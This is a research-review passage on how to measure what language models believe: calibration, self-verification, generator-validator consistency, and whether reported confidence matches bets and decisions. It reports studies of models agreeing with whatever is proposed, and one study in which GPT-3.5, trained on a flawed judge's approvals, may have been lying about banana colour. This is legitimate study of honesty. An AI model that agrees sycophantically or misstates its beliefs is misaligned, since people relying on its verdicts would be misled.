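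Reasoning first usually seems to help. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) put three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning in the prompts of models that had no special training for it. Their calibration improved on both datasets and all three measures. Since the weights stayed the same, this is better evidence for the effect of reasoning itself than a comparison between different models. But more reasoning isn't always better. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort.

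Reasoning can also raise a model's confidence for bad reasons. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies short phrases in models' reasoning that contribute to overconfidence. Preventing a model from writing those phrases improved its calibration more than letting it reason normally.

We can ask a model whether its answer is true in the same conversation or in a new one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* asks for a percentage directly after the answer, while the model can still see everything it wrote on the way there. That text may contain a useful calculation or the mistake itself. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probabilities depend substantially on which piece of reasoning it is continuing, which suggests that such a verdict isn't very independent. A new conversation containing only the question and the final answer gives a more independent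 judgement, but the original conversation is better for finding out what the model concluded there.

The tester can also ask the model to judge one claim or to choose between several. Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated when choosing between lettered answers. But a choice only shows which option the model prefers. If the options for the third US president are James Monroe and John Adams, a model that rejects both must still divide 100% of its probability between them. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Asking about one claim at a time avoids this problem, so it is the better way to find out whether a model believes a particular statement.

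Multiple-choice options also give the model information, since one of them is the right answer. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim research report, describes a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. Eight of 11 models improved the team's score on multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did so on factual questions with short answers. Several more did when the factual questions came with options. The gap between the two formats was smaller on a measure that corrected for models passing too often or too rarely, so part of it came from how cautious the models were rather than from what they could recognise.

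### Asking a different model

A second model can judge the answer instead. In Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, the second model doesn't have to give a verdict. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and the researchers calculate how unlikely it finds each token of that answer:

surprise = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t ln p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the probability the second model gives to token t. For a one-token answer, the surprise is 1 divided by that probability. Gorbett and Jana give the example of Llama-3-8B answering "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. If the second model gave that token a probability of 0.02, the surprise would be 50, compared with 2 for a token it gave a probability of 0.5.

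On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the second model's surprise detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty about its tokens. The second model didn't need to be stronger on this exam. Models of similar size from different developers often worked well, presumably because they make different mistakes. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's uncertainty did slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.75 for the second model's surprise.

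Gorbett and Jana also asked the second model directly whether the answer was correct. Its judgments scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on average across the four sets of questions, barely better than guessing. Comparing the answer with one the second model wrote itself scored between 0.76 and 0.90 but took more computation. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models judge answers better, so direct questions may work better with a larger second model.

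Checking one model's answers with another can fail when both models make the same mistakes. When Qwen-7B judged Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions that came with a supporting text, Qwen's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85. Even a successful check is evidence only about whether the answer is right, not about whether the first model believes it.

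### Failures and controls

A model may agree with whatever the tester proposes. If the tester checks only the model's own answers, and most of them are right, such a model will look accurate. Testers can address this by including false answers. In one of their tests, Michael and colleagues gave models ready-made answers, about half of them false. The models' average confidence was higher than the share of true answers, so they were too confident that some of the false answers were true. A tester should also record separately how often the model accepts true and false answers, because a combined average can obscure which kind of error the model makes.

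Reversed questions, which Li, He and Li used to test coherence, can also reveal a tendency to agree. If a model gives an 80% probability that its answer is correct and, in a separate conversation, a 60% probability that the same answer is incorrect, the total is 140%, so at least some of its agreement comes from a tendency to answer yes. A total well below 100%, like the one from Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, suggests a tendency to answer no. The tester should also swap the labels, so that "(A)" sometimes means false, in case the model favours one letter.

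The verdict may also depend on the wording of the check. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) kept a small model's answers fixed and changed only the instructions for judging them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.548 with the default instructions and 0.620 when the prompt described the task as an audit. The probability the model had originally given its answer had an AUROC of 0.611, so asking the model was less accurate than using that probability under the default wording and slightly more accurate under the audit wording. Testers can control for this by choosing several wordings in advance and reporting the results for all of them.

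Translation is a harder version of the same problem because it changes several things at once. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) varies the language of the question, the answer and the instructions separately. The model always chooses between the English words "True" and "False". In languages such as Japanese and Hindi, at least one of the translated words is usually several tokens long, so the probability of its first token would measure only part of the word.

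Models may also be biased towards their own text. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort a smaller model's answers into right and wrong more easily than a larger model's, and that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. Another possible explanation for these results is that a model's own wrong answers are the ones that seemed plausible enough for it to produce, so they are the hardest for it to reject. A model could be biased towards its own text without recognising it, because the same weights that made the text likely are used to judge it.

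To tell these explanations apart, a tester can mix in answers from other models and have a different model reword some of the answers without changing their content. If the tested model's confidence in an answer drops after the rewording, it was responding partly to the wording. If its confidence stays the same, the difficulty probably lies in what the model has learned.

The most persistent problem with asking a model to check its own answer is that it may repeat the error that produced the answer. Phalod compared ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, with TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B's judgments of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for answer probabilities averaged over tokens. On TruthfulQA, the same check raised the AUROC only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, scored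 0.363 on TruthfulQA under the default instructions, so it tended to rate its wrong answers as more likely to be true than its right ones. These models are small, but the contrast makes sense, because a model can catch a slip by looking again but will still have any false beliefs it learned when it checks.

Rewording the question won't reliably reveal such an error. Testers can include known misconceptions in the test to see how often the model endorses them, and compare its answers with a reliable source or with a model that has different training. But endorsing an error is a failure only if the tester wants correct answers. Suppose a model answers "John" to the question about Bruce Willis, then gives "John" a 95% probability of being true in several wordings and gives planted names 5%. The check has missed the mistake but provided good evidence that it is an honest one.

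## Measuring the gap between producing an answer and judging it

Researchers use the phrase "generator-validator gap" for two problems. A model may reject an answer it has just given, as ChatGPT did when it answered that 7+8 is 15 and then denied it. Or it may be more accurate at producing answers than at judging them, or the reverse, like someone who can't recall the score of an old basketball game but recognises it when a friend mentions it. A model that is right 70% of the time at both tasks has no gap in accuracy, but it can still contradict itself often, because it may get different questions wrong in each task.

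The previous checks, such as P(True), measured whether a model's verdicts match the facts. Measuring whether those verdicts match the model's own answers is harder than it sounds.

### Scoring agreement

Li and colleagues show that we can't measure the gap just by asking a model whether its own answers are correct and counting how often it says yes. A model that replies "correct" to everything would score 100%. They therefore add randomness to the test so that no fixed reply can score well.

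In one version, the tester randomises the request, asking the generator for a correct answer half of the time and an incorrect one the other half. The generator and validator are consistent if the validator outputs "true" when the request was for a correct answer and "false" when it was for an incorrect one. For example, a model asked for both kinds of answer to 89,541 − 9,374 might give 80,167 as the correct one and 98,815 as the incorrect one. It is consistent if it then labels 80,167 "true" and 98,815 "false". A validator that always outputs "true" now scores only 50%.

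The other version randomises the order of two options. A model rewrites a sentence to make it funnier, then sees the original and the rewrite in random order, labelled A and B, and picks the funnier one. A validator that always picks A also scores 50%.

Generator-validator consistency is the percentage of pairs that pass. Li and colleagues measured it in June 2023, so the figures are dated, but they show how much consistency depends on the task.

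| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 95.3% | 89.6% | 79.9% |
| Rewriting text in a given style | 94.3% | 92.6% | 74.6% |
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6% | 67.7% | 53.9% |
| Changing one number to reach a new total | 62.0% | 66.0% | 50.2% |
| Writing in the voice of a persona | 52.0% | 79.6% | 49.0% |
| Replying harmlessly to harmful questions | – | – | 51.6% |
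| Average | 75.8% | 79.1% | 59.9% |

Guessing scores 50%, so GPT-4's average is about halfway from guessing to perfect agreement, and the open model Alpaca-30B's average is only a fifth of the way.

These scores are convenient because they don't require an answer key, but a model counts as consistent even if it presents a wrong sum as correct and then accepts it. The scores also don't show whether the answer or the judgment caused an inconsistency. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model was asked to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as a gun control advocate, and it called the right to bear arms critical. It then judged that a supporter of the Second Amendment had probably written the text. That judgment was sensible, and the pair was inconsistent because the model had dropped the persona when writing. It would be odd to conclude that the model held conflicting beliefs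 about who would write such a text.

Ordinary errors can also produce a low score. Suppose a generator does what the tester requests 90% of the time, a validator judges correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Error rates of about 14% in each role would produce GPT-4's average. Developers can raise the score by fine-tuning a model on its consistent pairs, but a higher score would not show whether the answers the two roles agree on are true.

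### Why a correct answer can have a low probability

Li and colleagues only test answers that a model writes. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard by testing a whole list of candidate answers, right and wrong. Each answer gets two scores: the log-odds that the generator would produce it and the log-odds that the validator would accept it. The two scores should rise and fall together across the list, so the paper measures their correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

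The small open model Gemma-2-2B fell short of this standard in both directions. It answered "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". It ranked "fruit" first when completing a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, but answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. The overall correlation between the two scores was 0.76 for category questions like these and 0.58 for questions about synonyms. Part of that correlation comes from both scores being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Among right answers alone, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.33.

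Unlike the olive case, the poodle case need not be a real contradiction. "Dog" is the natural way to finish the sentence, so a model can be certain that poodles are mammals and still rarely complete it with "mammal." Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, make the same point with two names for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, so a good validator should accept both, but a good generator will produce "heart attack" far more often because people do. Raw probabilities therefore reflect both how likely an answer is to be correct and how common the phrase is.

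To separate the two, Rodriguez and colleagues work out how an ideally consistent agent would behave. The agent is unsure which answers to a question are correct, so it has a degree of belief in each possible list of correct answers. To answer, it draws a list according to those degrees of belief and picks an answer from that list. When someone asks it for an incorrect answer, it draws a list in the same way and picks something that isn't on it. For any answer y, we need three probabilities:

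- p_V is the agent's degree of belief that y is correct, which is also what its validator reports.
- p_G is the probability that it gives y when asked for a correct answer.
- p_W is the probability that it gives y when asked for an incorrect answer.

The agent gives y as a correct answer only if y is on the list it drew, which happens with probability p_V. Let a be its average chance of picking y from the lists that include it. Similarly, it gives y as an incorrect answer only if y is not on the list, which happens with probability 1 − p_V. Let b be its average chance of picking y in those cases. Then:

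p_G = p_V × a

p_W = (1 − p_V) × b

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_W) × r, where r = b / a

The left side is the validator's odds that y is correct. On the right side, dividing by p_W corrects for how common the phrase is, since a common phrase will also turn up often as a wrong answer.

Suppose the agent is 90% sure of each of the two medical terms. When a term is available, whether as a right answer or a wrong one, the agent picks "heart attack" 40% of the time and "myocardial infarction" 2% of the time. Then p_G is 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36 for the first term and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the second, a twentyfold difference. But p_W is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 for the first and 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 for the second, so the ratio of p_G to p_W is 9 for both. Odds of nine to one are a probability of 90%, which matches the agent's confidence in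 each term.

The leftover factor r compares how readily the agent says y as a wrong answer with how readily it says y as a right one. In the example the two are equal, so r is 1. Rodriguez and colleagues assume that r is close to 1 in general, because the frequency of a phrase should affect both choices alike. They acknowledge that they can't check this because r is too hard to estimate.

The assumption looks doubtful for questions with one right answer. An agent that takes Paris to be the capital of France will say "Paris" nearly every time it wants to be right. If it took Paris to be wrong, it would have thousands of other wrong answers to choose from, so b would be tiny and r would be far below 1. The ratio p_G / p_W would then greatly overstate the agent's confidence. To rank candidate answers to the same question, it is enough to assume that r is roughly equal for all of them, since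 it then changes every score by about the same factor and leaves their order alone.

The correction helped, even though language models aren't ideal agents and get little training in giving wrong answers on request. On questions asking for an example of a category, Gemma-2-9b-it's raw generator score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.669, and the corrected score reached 0.812. On prompts with checkable instructions, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders, the AUROC rose from 0.575 to 0.645. For Gemma-4-31b-it on programming exercises, it rose from 0.657 to 0.711.

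A correction that takes less compute divides by the probability of the answer without the question. It did much better on the instructions, with an AUROC of 0.81, but on programming it lowered the correlation with the validator from 0.34 to 0.22. So some of the apparent gap came only from differences in how common the answers were. Much of the gap remained, since no correction raised the correlation above 0.50 on any of the three tasks.

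### Why judging should be easier

People generally find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it, and there is a mathematical reason to expect something similar of language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a pre-trained model must make errors in its writing at a rate tied to how badly it sorts valid statements from invalid ones.

They imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are errors chosen at random from all plausible errors. They turn the model into a classifier by setting a threshold. If there are N_error plausible errors, the classifier calls a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/N_error. The inequality is:

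generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − N_valid / N_error − δ

Here N_valid is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration measure δ is the difference between the total probability the model puts on statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

The 2 comes from the test being half errors and half valid statements. If the classifier accepts 10% of the errors and rejects 30% of the valid statements, it is wrong on 20% of the test. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/N_error, and a tenth of all the errors are accepted, so the model will write one of them more than 10% of the time.

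The rejected valid statements account for 30% of the training text. If δ is near zero, the model also puts about 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for only a little of that, because there are N_valid of them and none below the threshold has probability above 1/N_error, so the rest must be on errors. The two parts add up to a generation error of at least about 40%, or twice the classification error.

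For birthdays, each right date has 364 wrong ones, so N_valid / N_error is about 0.3% and barely affects the inequality. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid such errors, but its probabilities would differ so much from those of the training text that δ would be close to 1 and the inequality would not guarantee any minimum error rate.

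The inequality explains why a model that sorts statements fairly well can still write many false ones, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot can check its own work. The classifier in the theorem is a threshold on the model's generating probabilities. The model is never asked for a verdict, and one given in words could be much less accurate. The errors in the test are also selected at random, whereas the errors a model writes are the ones to which it assigns high probability. Kalai and colleagues argue only that δ is small after pre-training, and later training might change that.

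### Learning, forgetting and updating a fact

To see the gap develop, researchers need to know exactly when a model was first trained on each fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore invented 150 facts in areas such as medicine, politics and religion, for example that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, two sizes each from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through these sentences, they asked the models to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was right. Neither kind of question appeared in the training data.

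All the models learned to verify answers before they could generate them. For a while, a model could judge the cure well above chance but almost never name it. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. The training loss, which developers normally watch, fell steadily and did not reflect these changes.

A plausible explanation is that judging an answer takes less information than producing one. The model can accept that two odd names belong together based on a vague association between them, but to answer the open question it has to produce "Hoibalbali" token by token. If so, it can succeed early at verification without having much that we would want to call a belief about medicine.

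Davidson and colleagues next trained the same models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences of general knowledge. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts. A model that can't produce an answer may still have learned it, and a test with only open questions would underestimate what the model knows.

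The last experiment rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer. The models soon generated the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge the answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a *multi-verse state* and explain that none of the new sentences stated that the old answer was wrong. Accepting both is a contradiction only when just one answer can be right; a disease, for example, can have two cures. When it is a contradiction, the model's judgments leave two candidate beliefs, even though the answers it generates suggest only one.

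Something similar shows up in commercial models. Davidson and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models a week and a place in the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, paired with the wrong song. The models accepted the wrong song more often if it had held that exact place a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect faded for songs five weeks away. The effect may come from old chart positions surviving alongside new ones, as in the experiment, but uncertainty about the date alone would cause the same mistakes.

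The order of learning also seems to hold for real facts. Davidson and colleagues tested commercial models on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither generate nor verify little-discussed facts, could verify but not generate somewhat better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known ones. An earlier study they discuss found no gap at all on a standard set of factual questions, perhaps because the models had already learned those facts thoroughly.

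### How much a "yes" is worth

The basketball results make it possible to calculate how much a verdict should change our minds. On games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right final score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, so it wrongly accepted 12%. Suppose a score has a 50% chance of being right before we ask, and the model says yes. By Bayes' rule:

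P(true | yes) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.40 / 0.46 ≈ 0.87

A "yes" raises the probability that the answer is correct from 50% to about 87%, and a "no" lowers it to about 19%. Davidson and colleagues describe a dispute between Alice, who remembers the score correctly, and Bob, who doesn't. If they ask the model about each score separately, it accepts only Alice's 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining 27% or so.

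If we ask the model for a score and then ask whether that score is correct, a "yes" is probably less than 87% reliable, even though the model's own answers are also right half of the time. Davidson and colleagues made their false scores by shifting the real ones at random by one to ten points. The model's own errors are more plausible to it than random ones, so it will probably reject fewer of them.

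The result is very sensitive to that number. Suppose the model rejects only 40% of its own errors, a figure chosen purely for illustration, and still accepts 80% of its correct answers:

P(true | yes) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

A "yes" now raises the probability that an answer is correct only from 50% to 57%. Even if the model accepted every one of its correct answers, the figure would be just 63%. If it rejected only 20% of its errors, it would accept right and wrong answers equally often, and a "yes" would give no information about whether an answer was correct. Anyone who wants to use a model to check its own answers therefore has to measure the rejection rate on errors the model actually made, because a rate measured on errors a researcher made up can be badly misleading.

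More reasoning doesn't solve this. Averaged over shares, basketball and lottery numbers, moving GPT 5.4 from low to medium effort raised its acceptance of true statements from 82% to 90%, but lowered its rejection of false ones from 64% to 61%. If half the statements are true, a "yes" is correct about 70% of the time at either setting. The extra effort mostly made the model answer "yes" more often, and its accuracy at generating answers stayed at 45%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, showed almost no tendency to agree at low effort and only a slight one at medium effort.

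Models also judge claims they appear to know nothing about. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest in its family, refused most open questions about the lottery, which seems right, since it never answered one correctly. But no model refused any request to verify a claim, and Nano's verdicts were no better than random. A Gemini model asked to verify the winning lottery numbers for a day in 2002 wrote that it couldn't look them up, reasoned that statements in prompts like this one are often accurate, and accepted them. Its verdict was a guess about the person asking, so it isn't evidence of what the model believed about the lottery.

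### When judging is not easier

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn to produce expert-like work without needing to understand it, whereas people nearly always need to understand a thing before they can produce it well. To test this, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in two forms, such as writing a summary of an article and choosing the right summary from several. Paid workers did only the choosing tasks, and the models' own answers were compared with reference answers that people had already written for each dataset. On 10 of 13 sets of language tasks, at least one model beat the human-written answers but did worse than the workers at choosing. Both models did so on seven.

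This is a comparison with people, so it doesn't show that the models judged less accurately than they generated. The two percentages also don't measure the same thing, because human raters decided whether a generated answer was acceptable, while the choosing task had one official right option. The results do undermine the assumption that anything able to write a good answer can recognise one. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered a question about the story by saying they had sketched only one design.

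GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the alternatives were obviously off-topic. When West and colleagues used subtly wrong alternatives, it was right 19% of the time, while people stayed consistently accurate. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones would presumably do better. But the drop shows how much a validator's score can depend on who wrote the wrong answers, which was also the problem with the basketball scores.

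The hardest alternatives to judge may be the ones the model writes itself. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024), whose subtitle says that language models struggle to tell their own responses apart, tests this directly. It has a model write several answers to a question, then look at them all and choose the best. The baseline is the accuracy of an answer picked at random from the same set. If two of four answers are right, a random pick is right half of the time, so the model's judgement adds something only if it does better than that.

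This is a fairer test of self-checking than one with invented errors, because both scores use the same answers. But only questions with a mix of right and wrong answers can reveal skill at judging, since the choice makes no difference when all the answers are right or all are wrong. Sampling at a low temperature, as *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* does, makes such questions less common. A small advantage over random picking could therefore mean that the model judges poorly, or that few questions had mixed answers.

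Davidson and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from treating different tasks as one. They distinguish recalling a fact, solving a problem whose solution is easy to check, and producing something that people judge by taste. A model can check whether a number solves an equation by substituting it, but it has no such procedure for judging a summary. They leave open why models are sometimes better at judging answers and sometimes better at producing them. On the evidence so far, models are clearly better at verifying facts they have half learned than at producing them, provided that the model didn't generate the wrong alternatives itself.

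Even when a model's answers and verdicts agree, the agreement may not be a good sign. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. Each of their 12 tests asks a model to produce something with a certain property and then asks the same model whether the result has it. For instance, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to answer the rewritten question. Because some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, they adjust each score:

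adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models varied a good deal, and their accuracy on the original questions didn't explain the differences. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then denied that the line had all of them.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model repeated a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for medical knowledge. They estimated that a model whose adjusted agreement was 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

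The finding deserves some caution because it holds between models but not within them. A model's consistency on a particular concept didn't predict its mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66), so the comparison rests on only ten models. It is also observational, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate consistency from a habit of saying yes, a problem Li and colleagues introduced randomisation to avoid.

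Leaving out one test weakened the association substantially. In that test, a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges its own reasoning. Many of the mistakes in triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) were similar. The advice was broadly right but left out a safety warning or the signs that should send someone to hospital. A model that readily approves incomplete explanations could look consistent on the test and also let incomplete advice through, even if neither behavior reflects a stable medical belief.

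## Comparing reported beliefs with decisions and with statements under pressure

The checks so far compare a model's statements with its other statements on the same point, so a model that tends to agree can pass them. Decisions provide a different kind of evidence. The tester asks the model how likely something is, then gives it a choice whose best option depends on that probability, without asking for the probability again. If the same belief produces both responses, the choice should fit the reported probability. A belief inferred from choices is called a revealed belief.

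### What a bet can reveal

Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance that a patient has kidney disease. In a new conversation, the tester offers it a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If p is the probability of disease, then:

expected gain = 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

If a bet wins 2 points or loses 1, a 60% chance of winning gives an expected gain of 0.8 points, so the model should accept. The bet breaks even when the chance of winning is one third. In general, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 1/(r + 1).

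By accepting this bet, the model only acts as if the probability were above one third, which fits a belief of 35% as well as one of 99%. Several bets narrow the range. If the model accepts this bet but refuses one that wins 1 point or loses 1, which breaks even at 50%, its revealed belief lies between a third and a half, which conflicts with the 60% it reported.

A model can also refuse a bet for reasons other than what it believes. Someone who hates losing might be 60% sure and still turn the bet down. A model might get the arithmetic wrong, or its training might have made it reluctant to recommend gambling. A good experiment therefore needs to test whether the model can do the task, and whether it chooses differently when the same choice isn't called a bet.

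### Scenarios and prediction markets

Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues tried an early version of this method in *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (2023), using advice instead of bets. In one scenario, Jeff's doctor has told him to eat more potassium, and the model can suggest a banana or an apple as a snack. A model that suggests the banana reveals a belief that bananas contain more potassium. They tested 12 propositions with 10 scenarios each and scored how consistently a model's choices pointed to the same belief.

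The original GPT-3 scored around 50%, no better than chance. Later versions that OpenAI trained to follow instructions reached up to 80%, and GPT-4 exceeded 90% with techniques that used more computation per answer. The researchers called these results preliminary. A model could also pick the banana just because "banana" and "potassium" often appear together in text, so the scenarios don't fully separate deciding from answering.

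The same project shows why one scenario isn't enough. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on answers approved by a judge that was systematically wrong about fruit, and the model learned to say that bananas are green. Asked what to paint with a girl whose favourite colour was yellow, it chose an apple over a banana, which suggests that it believed what it had said. But when an artist wanted a splash of yellow in a still life, it chose the banana, which suggests that it had been lying. These two choices alone fit a model with no settled belief about the colour of bananas at least as well as they fit one that was mistaken or lying.

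Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, used real bets on prediction-market questions. They began with a control. A model has $100 and sees a market that gives a fair coin only a 25% chance of landing heads. Each 25 cents buys a ticket that pays $1 on heads, so a dollar's worth of tickets is worth $2 on average, and a model told to maximise its expected money should bet everything on heads. If its utility is instead the logarithm of its money, which penalises large losses heavily, the best stake is:

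stake = (p − m) / (1 − m) of its capital

Here p is the model's probability and m is the market's. For the coin, this gives 0.25 / 0.75, or about $33. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got every version of this task exactly right. Of the seven models, only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side, so the others could at least tell which side was better.

Models did much worse when they had to supply the probability themselves. Pal and colleagues took questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after every model's training data ended. They asked each model for its confidence, then showed it the market's probability in a separate prompt and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model chose the side favoured by its reported belief at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets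 were further from the best bet than a bet of zero would have been.

Even if the models learned something from the market's probability, which they hadn't seen when they gave their own, that doesn't explain most bets on the wrong side. A model that starts at 60%, sees a market at 40% and comes down to 50% should still bet on the event, staking about $17 instead of $33. Only a model that fully adopts the market's figure has no reason to prefer either side. Some models may have done that and then picked a side for another reason, such as backing the favourite. The models did choose sides systematically, since their choices under the two kinds of utility had a correlation of about 0.9.

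Pal and colleagues also tested decisions that don't involve betting. In one experiment, the model could either answer a trivia question or call a search tool, which it was told would reliably return correct answers. No level of doubt is the correct one at which to search, so they measured only whether models searched more often when they were less confident. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no relationship, most models scored above 0 but well below 1. Mistral Small's stated percentages had almost no relationship to its searches.

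In the other experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should abandon an answer more often when it is less sure of it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than small open models.

Calibration barely predicted consistency. The correlation between the two averaged 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task accuracy. These figures are rough because they come from only seven models, but calibration and consistency are clearly different properties. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) makes the same distinction. A model that reports 90% confidence and bets accordingly is consistent, even if such claims are true only half the time.

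Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap and think both are probably partly right. The confidence measures may not capture the belief the model acts on, or the model may not have a fixed belief to capture. Their results give some support to the first explanation. Averaged over the experiments, stated percentages were far better calibrated than token probabilities but less consistent with the model's behaviour. This comparison is imperfect, though, because they didn't use every measure in every experiment.

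Some of the inconsistency also depends on what the model has written before it acts. When the researchers told the open models to end each answer with a confidence percentage, the models' reactions to challenges became more consistent with their confidence. The increase was 0.19 on the same scale when the researchers measured confidence by sampling.

Deciding whether to answer is another kind of bet. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. At 70%, answering would lose half a point on average. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models mostly keep answering even when wrong answers carry heavy penalties. Their stated confidence was informative enough that a simple rule based on it would have avoided large losses.

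### Whether a decision contains more than the report

These experiments assume that the model acts to earn the reward described in the prompt. If it doesn't, a strange bet may reflect an unexpected goal rather than a strange belief. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that don't require knowing the model's goal.

The first question is whether the reported probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then in a separate conversation diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy. If its report left nothing out, the disease should be equally common in the two groups. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second turn out to be ill, the model's decisions used information missing from its reports. This holds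 for any goals that depend only on the model's action and the patient's true condition.

The second test is whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. With two options, the model should diagnose disease more often when it reports a higher risk. Yamin and colleagues also let models defer the diagnosis, so they had to check whether any set of goals would make the pattern of all three choices consistent.

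The researchers applied the tests to heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They used GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, for a total of 16 combinations of model and task. All 16 failed the first test. To see how serious the failures were, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by 15% on average for Llama, but only by about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at high reasoning. Decisions clearly moved with reported risk in nine combinations, and at least weakly in six. The only exception was Llama's decisions about fever.

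So the reports were incomplete, though only slightly for the stronger models. A model can fail the first test even if it has only one belief. Suppose it believes the probability is 37% but reports 30% in one conversation and 40% in another, because it rounds and because sampling adds noise. Its decision still depends on the 37%, so the decision gives information about the belief beyond what either report gives.

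### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder designed their experiment with this possibility in mind. They ask each model many questions about the same case and test whether one hidden number, z, accounts for all the answers, rather than treating any single answer as the belief.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model sees a patient's details and considers screening for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it predicts which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

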